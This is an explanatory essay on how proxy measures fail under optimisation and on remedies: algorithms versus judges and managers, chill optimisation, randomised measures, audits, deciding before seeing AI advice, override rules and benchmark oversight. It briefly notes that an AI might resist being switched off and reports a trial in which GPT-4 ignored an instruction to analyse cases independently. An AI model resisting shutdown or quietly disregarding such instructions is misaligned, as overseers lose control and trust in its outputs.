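Releasing Anna causes less harm overall but worsens the judge's record on misconduct. A researcher who looked only at misconduct would wrongly call the release a mistake, and an algorithm that predicted misconduct perfectly would repeat that error.

This objection has less force against Angelova and colleagues' study than it might seem. In the city they studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who released Anna for her children's sake would be departing from the law. The researchers also checked whether judges were pursuing other aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but judges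 with smaller disparities also tended to be more accurate. The less accurate judges therefore don't seem to have been sacrificing accuracy for fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that their algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities together.

Such checks work only for aims that somebody has recorded. Hoffman and colleagues could test whether managers were choosing faster workers, but not whether they were choosing people who were kind to a struggling colleague. A better algorithm wouldn't help to check unrecorded aims. When Angelova and colleagues tried a more sophisticated one, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%, but the new algorithm still predicted the same outcome.

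### Where each side's evidence applies

The evidence for formulas is most convincing when people agree on one outcome and can eventually observe it in most cases. Bail in Angelova's city comes close because the law is so narrow. The researchers say their method would be hard to apply to sentencing or university admissions, where people may legitimately pursue several aims. Similarly, Grove's meta-analysis is good evidence about whether formulas or people better predict a given outcome, but not about which outcome a school or hospital should care about.

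The formula also has to keep working once people know about it. In the studies that Meehl and Grove collected, the people being assessed generally had little reason to game the formula, but job applicants have a reason to learn which answers earn a green rating. In Hoffman's firms, the benefit of the test seemed to grow over time, so there was no sign that applicants had learned to game it. But applicants would try much harder to game a test that decided admission to medical school.

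The four-hour rule is encouraging evidence for targets where what is measured directly causes the unmeasured good and the people under pressure still care about that good. It is much weaker evidence for targets based on essay marks or citation counts, because a student or researcher can raise those without learning or discovering anything.

The case for human judgement is stronger when a decision involves several aims, when the data may be wrong, or when a person can learn something important that the formula omits. The Allegheny workers whom Fogliato and colleagues studied could check a family's history for themselves. But extra information is not enough, since the weaker judges had it too and it made their decisions worse. A court cannot tell which judges will use it well from how long they have served. It would have to compare each judge's past decisions with the algorithm's, which could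 work because the judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

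## What helps people keep using their judgement?

The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study used their discretion freely and did worse than an algorithm, while naviHealth's case managers may have had almost no discretion. Telling people to decide for themselves therefore does little on its own. They also need a way to notice when a measure is failing, and a reason to trust it when it is working.

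Researchers have tested a few remedies in experiments, mostly changes to the order in which people see information and make decisions. Ideas for limiting optimisation are based on mathematical models, and most advice about designing measures on case studies. Rules about who may overrule an algorithm matter a great deal in practice, but researchers have hardly any direct evidence on which ones work.

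### Stopping before things get worse

If any fixed proxy eventually does harm, one answer is to keep changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how this could work in a model where they calculate each feature's sensitivity, roughly how much good an extra unit of resources would do there. The proxy counts only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and everything else stays fixed. The optimiser can then only trade something that matters little at the moment for something that matters a lot. If someone keeps updating the proxy and the model's Compactness condition holds, the world ends up in the best achievable state.

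In the earlier example with happiness and beauty, suppose happiness is at 4 and beauty at 2. An extra unit of resources then does four times as much good spent on beauty as on happiness, so the proxy should favour beauty until the two are level at about 3.32. But working this out requires measuring every feature and knowing how much each contributes to the true goal, and Neth points out that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

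Neth also describes a less demanding remedy, which he calls "chill optimization". People pick the best proxy they can think of, pursue it until they notice that things are getting worse overall, then stop and look for a better one. They only need to know whether things are improving, not how good they are. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even any improvement, because the proxy might do harm from the start. But it prevents people from carrying on for years while things get worse.

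A lot depends on how soon people notice the decline. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 in the example, utility rises from 4 to 6 as happiness increases to 4, and then falls. When happiness reaches 4.2, utility is about 4.9, so an overshoot of 5% erases more than half the gain. A school might take years to realise that its pupils had become less curious, and might then wrongly attribute the change to their phones. Neth adds that institutions may have legal reasons to continue even after they notice a decline, and that an AI might resist being switched off.

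Both remedies need judgement, because somebody has to notice a decline that the proxy doesn't show. Chill optimisation could help a school whose teachers still talk to pupils about what interests them, but it would do little for one where everybody now looked only at test scores. Karwowski and colleagues' automatic stopping rule doesn't need anyone to notice a decline, but somebody has to tell it how far the proxy might be from the true reward.

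A simpler limit is to stop rewarding people once they have done enough. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of a bonus for reaching a sales figure. Staff then have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than if they were rewarded for every extra sale. But limits can fail. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. People may also avoid doing too well in case their target goes up. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote a Soviet-era maxim that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%.

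The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed that a machine choose at random among highly rated options instead of always taking the top one. This would have helped the funder whose glitch inflated ten scores. Ten applications drawn at random from the top hundred would have had an average quality of about 9.5, compared with about 5 for the top ten. Random choice gives up some value when the scores are accurate, and its safety depends on the options in the pool.

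### Making measures harder to game

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people the measures will affect. One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which used to base bonuses only on the hours lawyers billed but switched to seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and integrity. It is much harder for a lawyer to fake all seven than to exaggerate the hours they worked.

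Most of the evidence comes from cases like this one, which doesn't show whether the firm's lawyers did better work afterwards. Choi and colleagues provide some experimental support, having found less surrogation when people's pay depended on several measures. Manheim notes that a school rating based half on reading and half on arithmetic gives art and science a weight of zero. Even a crude measure, such as hours of art teaching, would give the head teacher some reason not to cut art.

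Several measures can all omit the same thing. A school's maths scores, reading scores, attendance and graduation rate could all improve while its pupils got worse at weighing conflicting evidence. Such gaps are probably common, because people choose measures from what they know how to measure.

Measures can also share the same errors. Suppose several AI graders mark a set of essays. Each score is the essay's quality, plus an error that all the graders share, such as extra marks for long sentences, plus an error specific to that grader. If these three parts vary equally and independently, quality accounts for a third of the variation in one grader's scores. Averaging four graders raises this to 44%, and adding a fifth raises it to 45%. Adding more AI graders could never raise it above 50%, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error. But if the fifth grader were a human whose own error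 varied just as much, but who didn't have the shared error, the figure would be 54%.

Combining the measures into one score can also reverse a comparison. Suppose better-off pupils average 80 in one district and 82 in another, while poorer pupils average 60 and 64. Both groups score higher in the second district. But if 10% of pupils are poor in the first district and 50% in the second, the overall averages are 78 and 73, and the first district looks better.

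Manheim also suggests keeping measures secret or varying them. Exams already do this, since pupils know the subject but not the questions. Choosing measures at random can make gaming unprofitable. Suppose an employee can fake any one of five measures for £300, and the bonus is £1,000. If the firm always uses the same measure, faking it pays. If the firm draws one of the five at random after the work is done, faking one measure brings in only £200 on average. Someone whose honest work improves all five still earns the full £1,000.

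The scheme fails if one trick improves all five measures, and people may reasonably feel that a bonus shouldn't depend on a draw. Secrets also leak, or people work them out over time. Managers who choose the measures afterwards can favour their friends, so Manheim suggests letting them decide only which items to use from a list that everyone has seen.

Another safeguard is a separate check that nobody is rewarded for passing. Thomas and Uminsky cite Bevan and Hood's evidence that English hospitals reported seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, while only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Patients may misremember or start counting from a different moment, but a gap this large is a good reason to investigate. The national test that researchers compared with Texas's state test served the same purpose.

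It can be hard to keep such a check free of rewards. English schools give six-year-olds a phonics test that was meant to find children who might struggle to read, but it soon became a way of judging teachers and schools.

Random audits require somebody to read a sample of the work, but they don't need a second test. If an AI writes 1,000 reports and 5% of them contain a serious error, a person who reads 50 at random has about a 92% chance of coming across at least one of those. If only one report has an error, the chance is 5%. Audits are therefore good at finding common errors but not rare ones. They also give readers the regular practice they need to recognise errors.

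### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Medicine and aviation use checklists and compulsory pauses, known as cognitive forcing functions, to make people think before they act. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time helped them.

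In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, they either made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
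| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Making people decide first was not clearly better than making them wait or click.

Average accuracy over all the questions hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging by the table, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time on those questions, compared with 72% in the ordinary designs. If that difference is real, forcing raises average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a better AI, an employer who used forcing would get slightly worse routine work but catch more of the rare errors. That would be worthwhile for a hospital if those errors could kill somebody.

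When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, so an employer that chose software by staff preference could easily pick the wrong one. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, how often they found both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

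These were quick decisions about food, so the results may not carry over to more serious work. The research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that when 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. It also reports that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns writing with AI, warns that too much disruption can increase mental strain and make people perform worse.

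In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a judgement-first approach with 70 American doctors, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to discuss diagnoses. The doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group gave their own answers first, then saw the AI's opinion and a comparison of the two, and could revise their answers. The other group could consult the AI from the start.

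The doctors who decided first scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference. Deciding first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for seeing the AI first. That difference could also be chance, but among doctors who followed the instructions the gap was 92 seconds. The AI working alone scored 87%.

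These results give little evidence that deciding before they see the AI's advice makes doctors more accurate when the AI is very good. But the researchers didn't plant any errors in the advice, so they couldn't tell whether deciding first protects doctors when the advice is bad. The session also lasted only an hour, so it couldn't show whether doctors who always decide first keep their skills for longer, which may be the best reason for asking them to do it.

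The trial also revealed a flaw in the procedure. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the judgement-first cases. When it hadn't seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. Patients would have been getting a second opinion influenced by the first. Hospitals could avoid this by giving the AI the case alone and showing it the doctor's answers later.

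Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own view, which may be why the child welfare teams in Colorado dismissed risk scores they disagreed with. One possible solution is to send cases where the person and the AI strongly disagree to a second person who hasn't seen either answer. This would add little work if such disagreements were rare, but it needs testing.

### Choosing the strategy behind the measure

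Forcing functions act on one decision at a time. Making sure that people remember what the measure is for might have a more lasting effect. Choi and colleagues' 2013 study found less surrogation among managers who had chosen the strategy. The researchers were surprised to find that thinking carefully about a strategy without choosing it had no such effect.

If this holds in real organisations, the usual staff consultation is unlikely to help much, because employees are discussing a plan that somebody else has already settled. A hospital can't let every nurse choose its strategy, but it could let each ward decide which aspect of care to improve and then pick measures for it. However, people who choose a strategy might become reluctant to admit that it is failing, which would make chill optimisation harder.

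Measures that managers can adjust may also help. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested them in an experiment on decisions about new products. They reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and investing in one thing meant giving up another. A company in a stable market might therefore gain little from them.

### Who may overrule the score?

None of these methods helps people who aren't allowed to act on what they think. If the allegations about naviHealth are right, its case managers could have written down their own view of every patient first and would still have had to follow the algorithm. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch, which is a kind of override rule.

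The evidence on hiring and bail is a good reason not to let everyone overrule a score whenever they like. A sensible rule would give named people the authority to overrule it, protect them from punishment for doing so, and require them to record their reasons. The organisation would later compare the results with what the score would have achieved. The recorded reasons would help to distinguish someone who had noticed a fact the score missed, such as a broken leg, from someone who disliked an applicant's address. The comparison would show who should have more or less discretion.

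The closest evidence for protecting discretion comes from Imran Rasul and colleagues, whom Manheim cites. They found that autonomy made civil servants more effective. But they studied how officials are managed in general, so their research doesn't show whether officials overrule algorithms wisely.

Such a rule could go wrong if staff have to write a page to overrule a score and nothing to accept it, because busy people will accept it. A manager could make the effort more equal by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those where the person agreed with the score. Managers might also turn the number of overrides into a target.

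Reviewing results also takes time. Suppose a social worker makes 20 overrides a year and is right 60% of the time in the long run. In any one year, there is about a one in four chance that half or fewer of those overrides are right, so a manager who reviewed them annually would often misjudge a good worker. In many jobs, the manager would also never see what would have happened under the other decision.

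### Overseeing the measures themselves

AI regulators need to know when their own tests have stopped working. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that benchmarks quickly lose value because developers train models to do well on them. They argue that replacing each benchmark with a harder one only delays the problem, and they want regulators to move from "oversight as control" to "oversight as inquiry".

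For example, a company whose AI recommends content might measure success by how long people keep scrolling. Under this approach, engineers, independent researchers and users would meet regularly to discuss who was being harmed, what would count as evidence of failure and who had the right to raise a problem. They could then replace the measure if it rewarded the wrong thing.

Gasser and colleagues propose keeping benchmarks but making each one expire unless a review shows that it still measures what it was meant to measure. They would use several evaluators with different incentives and keep separate measures for qualities such as safety and fairness, since a single score can hide a decline in one of them. Warning signs would include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. When a measure failed,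 regulators would ask why they had thought it adequate and what should replace it.

Parts of what Gasser and colleagues propose already exist. The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale and to report serious incidents. American guidance on medical devices that use AI provides for plans in which the maker says in advance how it will change the software and check each change. But Gasser and colleagues accept that no existing institution can do everything they propose, and they report no trial of their proposal.

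They probably overstate the case when they say that every measure decays under enough pressure. The four-hour target seems to have saved lives while hospitals were under heavy pressure to meet it. Their example of the Hubble Space Telescope also supports adding a second, unrelated measurement, which is simpler than changing the philosophy of oversight. Hubble sent back blurred images after its launch in 1990 because its main mirror was about two microns out of shape. The instruments used to approve the mirror were badly calibrated, and there was no effective independent check that could have caught the error.

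Open-ended reviews are more useful than fixed thresholds when people disagree about what a test should measure, as they might about whether a chatbot is good for lonely teenagers. They also give reviewers more discretion, and companies have the money to fill review panels with friendly experts. A fixed threshold is crude, but an outsider can see whether a company has met it. Regulators could keep thresholds for dangers that everyone agrees on and use open-ended reviews to look for dangers that nobody has thought to measure.
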